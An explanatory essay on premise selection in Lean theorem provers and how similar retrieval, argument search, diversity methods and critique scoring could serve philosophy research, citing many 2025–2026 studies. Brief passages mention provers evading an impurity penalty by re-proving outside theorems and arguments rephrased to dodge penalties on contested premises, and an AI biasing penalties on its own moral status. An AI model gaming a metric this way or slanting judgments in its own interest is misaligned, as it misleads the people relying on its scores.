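The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose each list had only two and the goal about even squares were (3, 4). If Euclid's lemma were (4, 3), its similarity to the goal would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A theorem about triangles at (4, −3) would score 0.

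Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, says the retrieval step aims for recall, the share of the needed premises that it finds. Reranking aims for precision, the share of the chosen premises that the proof needs. Some selectors skip reranking, including LeanPremise, which Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*. They built it for LeanHammer, a tool that selects premises, sends the goal to an external prover and rebuilds the resulting proof in Lean. They found that reranking added little, because such a tool works well even with irrelevant premises but often fails if a needed one is missing.

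Finished proofs supply the training examples. If a proof uses Euclid's lemma, its goal and the lemma form a positive pair. A negative pair matches the goal with a theorem that the proof doesn't use. Hou takes negatives from premises that the selector had retrieved, which are harder to tell from useful ones than random theorems would be. Training then raises this quantity for each positive pair:

exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))

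Here s⁺ is the goal's similarity to the premise the proof used, each s⁻ is the goal's similarity to an unused premise, and τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.05, similarities of 0.8 for the used premise and 0.7 for a single unused one give 0.88. Swapping the two similarities gives 0.12.

A theorem that one proof doesn't use may still be relevant, since most theorems have several proofs. When Wang and colleagues trained Reap's selector, they therefore ignored an unused theorem if the model already rated it well above the premise that the proof used.

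### How much good selection helps

Zhu and colleagues tested LeanHammer on 500 Mathlib theorems kept out of the training data. The table shows the share of these theorems it proved with premises from different sources.

| Source of premises | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| ReProver, a neural selector trained to find premises for the next tactic | 22.3% |
| MePo, a symbolic selector with no neural model | 27.5% |
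| LeanPremise | 33.3% |
| LeanPremise and MePo, counting theorems proved with either | 37.6% |
| The human-written proof | 43.0% |

LeanHammer solved 21% more theorems with LeanPremise than with MePo, the best existing selector. The last row shows how much better selection could help. Even with the premises from the human proof, LeanHammer failed on more than half of the theorems, partly because its provers do not support some kinds of reasoning, such as induction.

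A theorem's place in the library might also indicate what it is useful for. Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025), in *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, built a graph that links each statement to the earlier ones it mentions, and used the links to adjust the embeddings. The top ten suggestions included 50.0% of the needed premises, compared with 39.6% for ReProver. However, removing parts of the graph did not lower the score. A single model found 48.5% of the premises with the full graph and 50.0% without the links between proof states and premises. Petrovčič and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may come from other changes to the training, such as using all the other theorems in the library as negative examples.

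All these selectors look for facts that help with the goal as stated, but a good proof may depend on describing the problem in different terms. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) cannot be factored into simpler polynomials with whole-number coefficients when p is prime. The classical proof makes a substitution and then applies a test called Eisenstein's criterion. Mathlib allows a shorter proof with three lemmas. One rewrites the quotient as the sum 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹, another identifies this sum as a *cyclotomic* polynomial, and a third states that cyclotomic polynomials cannot be factored. The lemmas come from distant parts of the library, and the original problem doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials.

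LeanSearch v2, released in May 2026, looks for the whole set of premises that a theorem needs. A language model sketches a proof and describes the result that each step would require. The system searches for each result, and a filter discards unhelpful candidates, even if that leaves none. The same model then judges whether the library can support the sketch. If not, the model revises the sketch and the system searches again, up to three times.

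Gao and colleagues tested this on 69 research-level theorems. They divided the premises of each proof into groups of interchangeable lemmas, about three per theorem. The top ten suggestions from LeanSearch v2 covered 46.1% of the groups. DIVER, a general system for searches that require reasoning, covered 38.0%. The best selector designed for single proof states covered 9.3%, and LeanPremise covered 4.8%. Gao and colleagues attribute these last two scores to the selectors being made for a different task.

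They also measured the effect on proofs by giving the same prover different retrieval systems. On 100 graduate-level algebra problems, the prover solved 20 with LeanSearch v2, 16 with the next-best system and 4 with no retrieval. On 50 other theorems, it solved 7, 5 and 2. Retrieval clearly helped, but LeanSearch v2 led the next-best system by only a few problems. Stronger agents may need good retrieval less, because they can reword a failed query or prove a missing lemma themselves.

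Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on 244 competition problems. Reap solved 195 with its usual neural selector, 185 with a rule-based one called SineQuoNon and 165 with MePo. SineQuoNon came close even though Reap had trained only with the neural selector, so simple rules can work well, at least on competition problems.

### Searching the philosophical literature

The same technique can search philosophy papers. In *Play a Game to Improve a Philosophical Research Tool*, David Bourget describes a plan to embed more than 1.5 million full texts for PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy he co-founded. The system would embed each paragraph-sized passage separately, so a user could ask who argues for a particular claim. Unlike a keyword search, it could find passages that make the claim in other words.

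Philosophy has no finished proofs to learn from, so Bourget created a game that collects training pairs from people. A player submits an expression, a second one with nearly the same meaning, and a decoy that a model might wrongly rate as closer to the first. For example, a player might enter "free will is compatible with determinism", "compatibilism" and, as the decoy, "free will is incompatible with determinism". The second expression serves as a positive example and the decoy as a difficult negative one.

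Bourget's embedding model is designed to measure whether two texts share a topic, regardless of whether one implies or contradicts the other. It may therefore place a defence of causal decision theory close to an attack on it. That is acceptable for a first pass, since a search needs both. But a reranking model would then have to compare each passage with the claim being investigated and classify the passage as supporting the claim, attacking it or drawing a distinction that changes it.

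Some of the most useful material may come from distant subfields. Someone asking how much passing an evaluation justifies trusting an AI system could learn from philosophers of science who study when experimental results hold outside the laboratory, or from epistemologists who study when to believe a speaker whose claims one can't check. Like the cyclotomic lemmas, this work may share no vocabulary with the question. A philosophical version of LeanSearch v2 could sketch an argument, then search for what each step needs. For the step "behaviour in the test is a guide to behaviour in use", it would look for any discussion of inference from a sample to a different setting.

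Himmelreich and Meyer's *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* presents PhilLit, a tool meant for crossing subfields in this way. They announced it in February 2026. PhilLit runs on Anthropic's Claude and searches PhilPapers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and several general databases. It writes a 3,000- to 4,000-word overview organized around the main positions, with an annotated bibliography. A review costs about $9 to $13. PhilLit checks each bibliographic detail against a database and deletes any it cannot confirm.

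These checks can prevent invented references, but a review may still misrepresent a real paper. Himmelreich and Meyer say they don't know how accurate and comprehensive the reviews are, and they planned two studies in which philosophers would assess reviews on topics they know well. Claudistotle's *Philosophy Research, Automated* presents a similar tool and advertises "zero hallucination" based on the same kind of citation check. *Writing Anima*, from HAI Lab at Oxford, instead criticizes a draft from the perspective of texts that the user chooses. None of these projects has yet published a figure comparable to the 46.1% for LeanSearch v2. To produce one, experts would have to list the considerations that a question needs, as Gao and colleagues did for their 69 theorems.

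### Why citations are weaker evidence than proofs

A citation is the nearest philosophical equivalent to the use of a lemma, but it is weaker evidence that the argument depends on what is cited. A Lean proof fails to check if a lemma it relies on is missing, whereas many papers would be just as convincing without half of their references. A commenter on Bourget's post points out that people sometimes cite articles they haven't read, only because someone else cited them.

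The absence of a citation is even less informative. In the comments on PhilLit, Himmelreich says he often discovers months later that he missed publications that would have been crucial. A model that learned from his papers would treat that work as irrelevant. It would also learn to link each question with the authors that people in the field already read, and if philosophers followed its suggestions, those authors would be cited even more. Himmelreich and Meyer argue that a systematic search could instead look for neglected topics and traditions. This would work only where the databases cover them and someone asks for them.

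Published replies could provide better training data. When a critic shows that a paper overlooked a relevant argument, the paper and that argument form a positive pair that the paper's citations would not provide. Researchers could also test a selector on such pairs by giving it the original paper and checking whether it finds the overlooked argument.

No selector can find a consideration that nobody has written down. For example, a search in 1990 would probably have missed the simulation objection in the debate about Newcomb's problem, since nobody seems to have published it until much later. So although an empty result in LeanSearch v2 is a reason to try another proof, in philosophy it may mark a place where a new argument would be especially valuable.

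Whether a retrieved premise is true also matters. Every theorem in Mathlib has a checked proof, so retrieving an irrelevant one only wastes the prover's time. A premise from the philosophical literature may be false, and a valid argument that uses it can then lead to a false conclusion. A search that selected the shortest valid argument would favour sweeping premises, because one sweeping premise can replace several narrower ones.

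### Charging for contested premises

One possible remedy uses LEVER's measure of topical impurity. Jain and colleagues identify a theorem's subject from the library folders and name groups that contain the terms in its statement. A library theorem used in the proof is impure if both its folder and its name group fall outside that subject, unless it is a very general lemma. The proof's impurity is how many times it uses impure theorems. For example, one lemma states that a certain right triangle has area ½. A proof that slices the triangle and integrates uses impure theorems 25 times, while a proof that cuts a square in half uses them 6 times.

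LEVER adds the price of impurity to the remaining cost of computing:

total = computing cost + λ × impurity

The user chooses λ, the dollar value of avoiding one impure use. LEVER achieved its 42% reduction in impurity with λ set to $0.10, and its proofs were 10% longer than the NearAI agent's. With λ set to $0.01, the reduction was only 15%.

A philosophical search could charge for contested premises in the same way. Suppose it is looking for an argument that a developer should let its chatbot end abusive conversations. The short argument has four premises:

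1. Any system that acts to avoid something has a morally important interest in avoiding it.
2. The chatbot ends abusive conversations when it can.
3. Letting it do so costs little.
4. Developers should protect morally important interests when doing so costs little.

The long argument has seven:

1. The chatbot might have morally important interests.
2. If it does, abusive conversations might seriously harm them.
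3. The chance that both are true is too large to ignore.
4. Letting the chatbot end such conversations would prevent much of the harm.
5. Letting it do so costs little.
6. Letting it do so creates no comparable risk for anyone else.
7. Developers should take a cheap precaution against a chance of serious harm that is too large to ignore, if the precaution prevents much of the harm and creates no comparable risk.

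Suppose that researching and defending each premise costs $1, and that the charge for a premise is the share of a panel of philosophers who reject it. If 70% reject the short argument's first premise and 5% reject each of the others, the short argument's charges total 0.85. The long argument's total 0.35 if 5% reject each of its premises. The preferred argument then depends on λ:

| Price λ | Short argument: 4 + 0.85λ | Long argument: 7 + 0.35λ | Cheaper |
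|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.00 | $7.00 | Short |
| $4 | $7.40 | $8.40 | Short |
| $6 | $9.10 | $9.10 | Equal |
| $10 | $12.50 | $10.50 | Long |

Adding up the shares that reject each premise can mislead when small doubts accumulate. If 20% of the panel rejected each of the modest premises, the totals would be 1.30 for the short argument and 1.40 for the long one, so the short argument would be cheaper whatever the value of λ. Yet if doubts about different premises were independent, 15% of the panel would accept the whole short argument and 21% the whole long one. A penalty of −log(1 − d) for each premise, where d is the share that rejects it, fixes this because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the shares that accept. With natural logarithms, the long argument becomes cheaper once λ exceeds about $9.60. A premise that everyone rejects gets an infinite penalty, as a false goal does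 in LEVER.

Jain and colleagues found that if their search assumed an open goal would add no impurity, starting again always looked better than continuing, so they assumed four impure uses instead. A search over philosophical arguments would have the same problem, because an argument that nobody has written yet seems free of contested premises. The search should assume that an unwritten argument will need a typical number of them, or it will keep abandoning good arguments to start new ones.

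The other problem is evasion. A prover can lower its impurity count by proving its own copy of an outside theorem, although Jain and colleagues found that this barely affected their results. Evasion is easier in prose. The contested premise about the chatbot could become three milder ones: that a system which avoids something disprefers it, that what a being disprefers is bad for it, and that what is bad for a being matters morally. Each sounds reasonable alone, but "disprefers" may describe mere behaviour in the first and a felt attitude in the second. Asking the panel whether it accepts all three together, with the word used in one sense throughout, would help reveal any such shift in meaning.

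### Who sets the price?

The right λ depends on what the argument is for. A company justifying a policy to people with very different views has reason to set it high, while a philosopher exploring what follows from a radical premise can set it to zero. A system could also run the search at several values of λ and report the value at which its choice changes, which is $6 in the first version of the example.

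Setting the penalty for each individual premise is harder. A survey measures how many people reject a premise, not how likely it is to be false. A panel of slave owners would have set a very high penalty for the premise that enslaved people's interests count equally. A developer that would have to pay for better treatment of its chatbots has a motive to set the penalties too high for premises about their interests, and an AI system that set penalties for arguments about its own moral status could have the opposite bias.

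Publishing the charges would let readers substitute their own. If only 30% of a different panel rejected the premise about avoidance, the long argument would become the cheaper one at $30 instead of $6. The choice of panel can therefore determine which argument the search ranks higher, even when everyone agrees on λ.

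## Proposing lines of argument that differ from one another

A search can choose only among proposed arguments, however carefully it penalizes contested premises. If a language model writes twenty arguments and eighteen are versions of the same one, the search has at most three distinct options. Theorem provers face the same problem with tactics and plans, but they can detect repetition much more reliably than a system that works with prose.

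### How provers keep their options varied

Reap requests more tactics for a state as the search visits it more often. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives a simple version of this rule and allows √(n + 1) different tactics, rounded up, at a state with n visits. A state with 8 visits gets 3 tactics, and one with 99 visits gets 10. A similar square-root rule from He and colleagues counts only the steps that Lean has accepted, so failed attempts don't count toward the limit. When an attempt fails, Lean's error message helps the model repair it.

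Trying more tactics helps only if they produce new proof states, and a prover can test this exactly. *Aristotle* treats two Lean states as the same if their goals, hypotheses and local variable names all match. If simplifying hypothesis A and then B leads to the same state as simplifying B and then A, the prover stores that state once. The search tree then becomes a graph, and work on the shared state applies to both routes. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes the same technique in a prover for security protocols.

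This test can miss duplicates. Two states that differ only in a variable's name count as different, as do two goals that are mathematically equivalent but written differently. These misses waste some computing. The test rarely merges states that differ in an important way, because it requires an exact match.

LEVER writes a whole new plan when the current one seems to need too much work to finish. Starting over helps only because the model's repeated attempts at the same goal produce plans that need quite different amounts of work.

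### Recognizing a repeated argument in prose

Two philosophical arguments can make the same point in different words, and changing a single word can produce a different position. On one proposal, for example, knowledge is justified true belief that rests on nothing false. A teacher counts 31 pupils, when there are really 30, and concludes that a bus with 50 seats has room for them all. Her belief rests on a false count, but it seems clear that she knows there is enough room. A defender can reply that knowledge must not rest *essentially* on anything false. The counterexample defeats only the original version, so a program that merged the two versions would lose the reply.

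Embeddings are too crude to detect such differences. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor likening time to a river and one likening it to a thief. The median embedding similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A search that merged all responses with similarity above 0.8 would discard many real alternatives.

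A better substitute for comparing exact states is mutual entailment, which counts two texts as equivalent if each implies the other. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, use it as follows:

1. A language model proposes several next steps.
2. A smaller model takes each pair of steps and judges whether each one implies the other.
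3. The program groups the steps that imply each other.
4. The search treats each group as one branch and adds up the probabilities of its members.

For example, the program groups "How many pages did Julie read yesterday?" with "What is the number of pages Julie finished reading yesterday?" On 400 school mathematics problems, this search answered 85.0% correctly with an average of 83 model calls per problem, compared with 82.5% and 128 calls for an existing tree search without the grouping. The results on 400 school science questions were similar.

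Philosophical claims are harder to compare than questions about Julie's reading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the models disagreed with the majority label on 28% to 36% of the pairs. A third of the pairs were drawn from those that people disagreed about most, so the models would probably do better on clear cases, but much of philosophy consists of unclear ones.

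Even a perfect entailment test would merge different arguments if it compared only their conclusions. In Newcomb's problem, the expected-value argument and the policy argument both conclude that the player should take one box, but they face different objections. The test can also separate claims that a search should treat together. The claim that GPT-5 is conscious implies that some AI system is conscious, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the test would separate the two claims even though much the same evidence bears on both.

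An AI system exploring philosophical questions should merge two arguments only when there is strong evidence that they match, because a mistaken merger can remove an argument from the search, while a missed duplicate only costs money. The system should also store the wording of both, so that it can separate them if someone points out a difference.

### How much do models' proposals vary?

Professional philosophers disagree about most major questions. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether language models reproduce that disagreement. They collected the profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to the PhilPapers survey, which asks about 100 philosophical questions. They then gave each philosopher's institution, doctorate, specializations and interests to seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Llama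 3.1 8B, and told each model to answer as that person would.

Shi and Haupt placed each answer on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and calculated the variance for each question. The variance is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.25 if half the group accepts a view and half rejects it. The average variance was 0.062 for the philosophers and ranged from 0.026 to 0.043 for the models. On ten questions, Claude gave every simulated philosopher the same answer.

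The models also relied on stereotypes. Across the 1,785 philosophers in the full 2020 survey, the strongest correlation between a philosopher's background and a position was 0.29. GPT-5.1 produced a correlation of 0.93 between specializing in the philosophy of biology and holding a biological view of personal identity, a link absent from the survey data. Some stereotypes were accurate, such as that specialists in the philosophy of religion are much more likely to be theists, but the models exaggerated others. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason in the survey, but 69 points more likely in the models' answers.

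Fine-tuning made a model's combinations of philosophical views more realistic but its answers less varied. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 real survey answers, teaching it to prefer each philosopher's answer to the opposite one. The correlations between its answers to different questions moved closer to those between the human answers, and a standard measure of the gap fell by 60%. But the variance of its answers dropped from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every simulated philosopher.

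The test's design may explain part of the missing variety. Shi and Haupt set each model to give its single most likely answer. If 60% of philosophers with a certain profile were physicalists, even a perfectly informed model would answer "physicalism" for all of them. The philosophers also skipped about 81% of the questions, while the models skipped far fewer. So the models may be able to produce arguments for the missing positions when prompted differently.

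A leaning shared by several models can still distort a search. The informal survey *llms views on philosophy 2026* (2026) asked several models the PhilPapers questions, five times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 took one box in Newcomb's problem every time, although more philosophers favour taking both. A search that used only these models might develop the case for one box in detail and neglect the other side.

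In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied freely written text instead of survey answers. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between the responses of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

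Those numbers overstate how alike the models are, since different ideas often score above 0.8 when they answer the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues still found an effect after allowing for this, though a smaller one. Pairs of responses in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Neither team had a matching set of human responses, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

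The same 750 responses contained 36 other comparisons, some of which appeared only a few times. These rare ideas matter for a search, which needs only one copy of each. An idea that appears in 1% of responses takes 100 attempts to find on average. Repetition therefore increases the number of responses needed to find unusual arguments and makes good duplicate detection more valuable.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that training a model to be more accurate should reduce the range of its likely answers. Similar proposals are therefore not always a fault. Lean can show whether a tactic works even if every model proposes it, but there is no comparable way to tell whether an argument about consciousness that every model proposes is good or just a shared habit.

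### When agents read each other's work

Having agents talk to each other may not be enough to produce new ideas. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had groups of three agents talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped changing much. The embedding distance between the first 10 rounds and the last 500 averaged only 0.192, where 0 would mean no change in direction. Reddit discussions of similar length on matched topics ranged more widely.

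Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies across ten models and 73 conditions. These included new prompts, larger groups and random disturbances every 30 rounds, but none reliably restored variety. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 about 36-fold, but its semantic diversity within a conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model for diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because each one degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

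An investigation of a philosophical question differs greatly from a conversation with no topic and no outside information, because an agent can find new material by searching the literature and an argument graph gives it specific claims to attack. But a single model that read only its own output showed much the same pattern as the groups, so more discussion may not produce the arguments a search is missing.

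### Why agreement among agents is weak evidence

When 90 of 100 agents find an objection convincing, it is tempting to treat the matter as nearly settled. How much their agreement shows depends on how often they make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts *k* correlated judgements into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

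Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. If each judgement has variance σ², the average of *n* independent judgements has variance σ²/n, and the average of *k* correlated judgements has variance (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

Kohli applied the formula to the nine models that judged whether sentences implied each other. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.391, so the effective number of judgements, n_eff, was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more models would barely help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. The table shows what happens at this correlation and at two lower ones.

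| Number of agents | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Because the models shared mistakes, combining their votes brought almost no improvement. The majority vote of all nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

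Nobody has measured ρ for judgements about philosophical arguments. It could be higher than in Kohli's test, since models may share whole positions, as they seem to on Newcomb's problem. It could also be lower if the agents use different sources.

Correlated agents can still be useful for proving theorems, because only one of them has to find a proof. OpenAI's 10,000 agents needed a single success on the Navier–Stokes problem, which Lean could confirm. In philosophy, a large group of agents might explore one branch thousands of times and appear to confirm it. If 10,000 agents chose their arguments the way the models chose metaphors for time, about 8,000 would work on the same argument.

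### Making proposals differ

One remedy is to choose the kind of argument before the model writes anything. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues' STATe system (*STATe-of-Thoughts*, February 2026) does this. For each step in a case for banning single-use plastics, a controller chooses a subtopic, such as the success of existing bans, and a structure, such as argument by example. For argument by example, the program begins the step with "For example", and the model continues from there. A judge model scores the results, and the search extends the best ones.

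Bamberger and colleagues first tested STATe on 100 creative-writing prompts, with eight responses to each. It produced an average of 4.94 distinct responses per prompt, compared with 2.41 for ordinary sampling. The best alternative, which listed the same options in the prompt and had the model reason before answering, produced 3.76. STATe's responses were also rated higher in quality. However, the templates in this test varied the writer's personality and intended audience, so the result may not carry over to philosophical arguments.

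The templates controlled the arguments about plastics. A judge model classified 99.7% of the steps as having the assigned structure and 87.8% as discussing the assigned subtopic. Since the program recorded every choice, Bamberger and colleagues could also study which sequences of moves the judges preferred. They then generated arguments from promising sequences that the search had not yet tried, and these won 78.7% of comparisons with arguments from random sequences. However, the judges rated persuasiveness, which is a poor guide to soundness.

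An AI system for philosophy could build its templates from the six moves in an argument graph. For the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem, it could request an attack on each premise, an attack on the inference, a distinction and so on. A template for a predictor whose prediction depends causally on the player's choice might have led to the simulation objection much earlier. But that template is easy to write now that the objection exists, and a fixed list of moves will not include every useful one. The interfaces to GPT, Claude and Gemini also don't let a program write the opening words of a response, so a system that uses them would have to put the template in the instructions, which worked less well in the creative-writing test.

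Simply asking for originality seems to achieve less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of their request for metaphors, including one that told the model to predict what most models would write and then write something else. The responses were more varied according to the embedding measures, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of them, but the number of distinct ideas did not increase.

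Assigning positions to agents can correct a leaning they share. OpenAI put agents on both sides of the Navier–Stokes question, and a philosophical system could similarly tell half its agents to defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Shi and Haupt's results suggest that the instruction should name the position rather than a type of philosopher, since a model asked to argue like a specialist in ancient philosophy may produce a stereotype.

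Agents may abandon their assigned positions once they start talking. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule. Each agent began with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. The agent groups still reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not track accuracy. Discussion can therefore quickly remove the variety that human starting points supply. A system could preserve more of it by having agents develop their arguments separately and compare only the finished versions.

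Published texts are another source of human positions. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* finds that newer models give more varied information than older ones but less than a web search does, and that letting a model retrieve documents increases variety. This is one more reason to search the philosophical literature before generating arguments.

The evidence on combining different base models is mixed. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents generated ideas together. Using three different models increased the diversity of ideas by 34% and 15% in two kinds of group where some agents had more authority than others, but diversity fell by 4% in groups of equals. Kong and colleagues found no reliable benefit from mixing model families, and the nine models in Kohli's test came from seven companies.

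Low correlation alone is also not enough. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) compares models that rated AI-generated responses in debates. Frontier models agreed closely with each other, especially within the same family, while some small Llama models correlated with them at only 0.17 to 0.27. The small models correlated just as weakly with each other. They may have noticed different things, or their ratings may have contained a lot of random error.

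### More variety, more weak arguments

A system that must make every kind of move against every claim will produce many bad arguments, because some inferences have no flaw and some distinctions serve no purpose. With six kinds of move and 50 claims, it would generate 300 proposals whether or not 300 good ones exist.

Suppose ordinary sampling produces 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are worth pursuing. Forced variety also produces 1,000, but only 50 are worth pursuing, including several that ordinary sampling would miss. A scorer passes 90% of the good proposals and 20% of the weak ones. With ordinary sampling, it passes 180 good proposals and 160 weak ones, so 53% of the proposals it passes are good. With forced variety, it passes 45 good proposals and 190 weak ones, so only 19% are good. To get back to 53%, the scorer would have to pass no more than about 4% of the weak proposals while still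 passing 90% of the good ones.

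## Scoring a line of argument before it is finished

A prover's value function makes predictions that can later be checked. LEVER estimates how many dollars a subgoal will cost to prove, and once Lean accepts a proof, the estimate can be compared with the amount spent. Philosophical arguments have no comparable point at which they are finished. If a system rated the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem as 70% complete, no later event would show whether the rating was right, because nobody can say what the complete case would contain.

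A score for philosophical arguments must therefore predict something else. It could estimate how badly the known objections damage an argument, which experts can judge now, or it could estimate the argument's *pursuit-worthiness*, which is how much it deserves further work rather than how likely it is to be right. A familiar argument may survive every objection but leave little to discover, while a rough new objection may deserve a week's work even if it will probably fail. The work could be justified because the objection would undermine several arguments at once if it succeeded, as the simulation objection would in Newcomb's problem. So far, language models have come closer to matching experts at judging objections than at picking promising directions.

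### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

The dataset from Cooper and colleagues is the main attempt to build a score of the first kind. It contains 442 texts that each state a position and 951 critiques, each objecting to one of those positions. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them and five other people rated some, typically spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short one.

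The project assumes that people can judge an argument more easily than a conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Bob could object that an act's consequences are not all that matters, since most people think it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Or he could object that the theory fails if the universe contains an infinite amount of well-being. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central, that the second is harder to dispute, and that the second is almost irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

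Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique argues |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
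| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Raters start the overall score by multiplying centrality by strength, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. The product estimates the fraction by which the critique should reduce a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are each 50% likely to be true, independently, and that either one would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance. If X were false, Z's chance would fall to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of (75 − 50)/75 = 1/3. If the critique halves confidence in X, its strength is 1/2 and the product is 1/6. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since lowering X to 25% lowers Z from 75% to 62.5%, a drop of one sixth.

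Multiplying centrality by strength also removes an ambiguity about which claim an argument targets. Suppose a critic of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, shows that it fails some criterion and wrongly insists that the criterion is extremely important. One rater might think the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting meets all the important criteria, and give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another might think the target is the claim that it meets this particular criterion, and give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. The product is 0.1 either way. Cooper and colleagues found such cases so common that they compare raters and models only on the product.

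Several other rules in the rubric would suit a search. A critique gains no strength from an appeal to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject dualism. A critique gets a very low score if it defeats only one of two equally plausible readings of the position. It loses some strength if a small, obvious change to the position would avoid the objection. The last two rules favour objections that would survive a defender's first reply.

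An argument graph could use the products to score unfinished arguments. If an argument faces two independent critiques with products of 0.5 and 0.2, a reader should keep (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 40% of their initial confidence in it. But two versions of the same critique would lower the score twice, and an argument that nobody has attacked would keep 100%. The score reflects only the critiques made so far, so it is a poor guide to how the argument would fare after more work.

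### A critique that fooled a model

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because premise 1 only reports what someone believes and could be true even if Bertie had no such duty. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique correctly finds the fault in premise 2. The argument works only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

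Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 overall. Like the experts, it rated the critique as attacking something central, but it scored the critique's strength at 0.9, while the experts gave 0, 0 and 0.1. The model correctly identified premise 1 as a description of a belief, then treated the belief's moral content as if the premise asserted it. It had matched the critique to a well-known kind of fallacy without checking whether the argument commits that fallacy.

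This was one of Opus 4's largest errors, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical case of a model reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that methods such as adding worked examples to the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

The high score could cause a problem even though the position does fail. A search might mark the position as refuted because of the first critique and stop looking for others. If a defender then pointed out that premise 1 only reports a belief, the system would reopen the position with no record of the objection that actually defeats it.

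### How close models come to the experts

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues mainly use the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. Take two critiques, i and j, of the same position, where the expert gave i the higher overall score, so that rᵢ > rⱼ. The model's error on this pair is:

- 0 if the model also scores i higher
- rᵢ − rⱼ if the model scores j higher
- (rᵢ − rⱼ)/2 if the model gives both the same score

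The final figure averages these errors over the pairs for each position, then over all positions. If an expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, reversing them gives an error of only 0.02. Reversing the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia gives an error of 1 by Emery Cooper's ratings.

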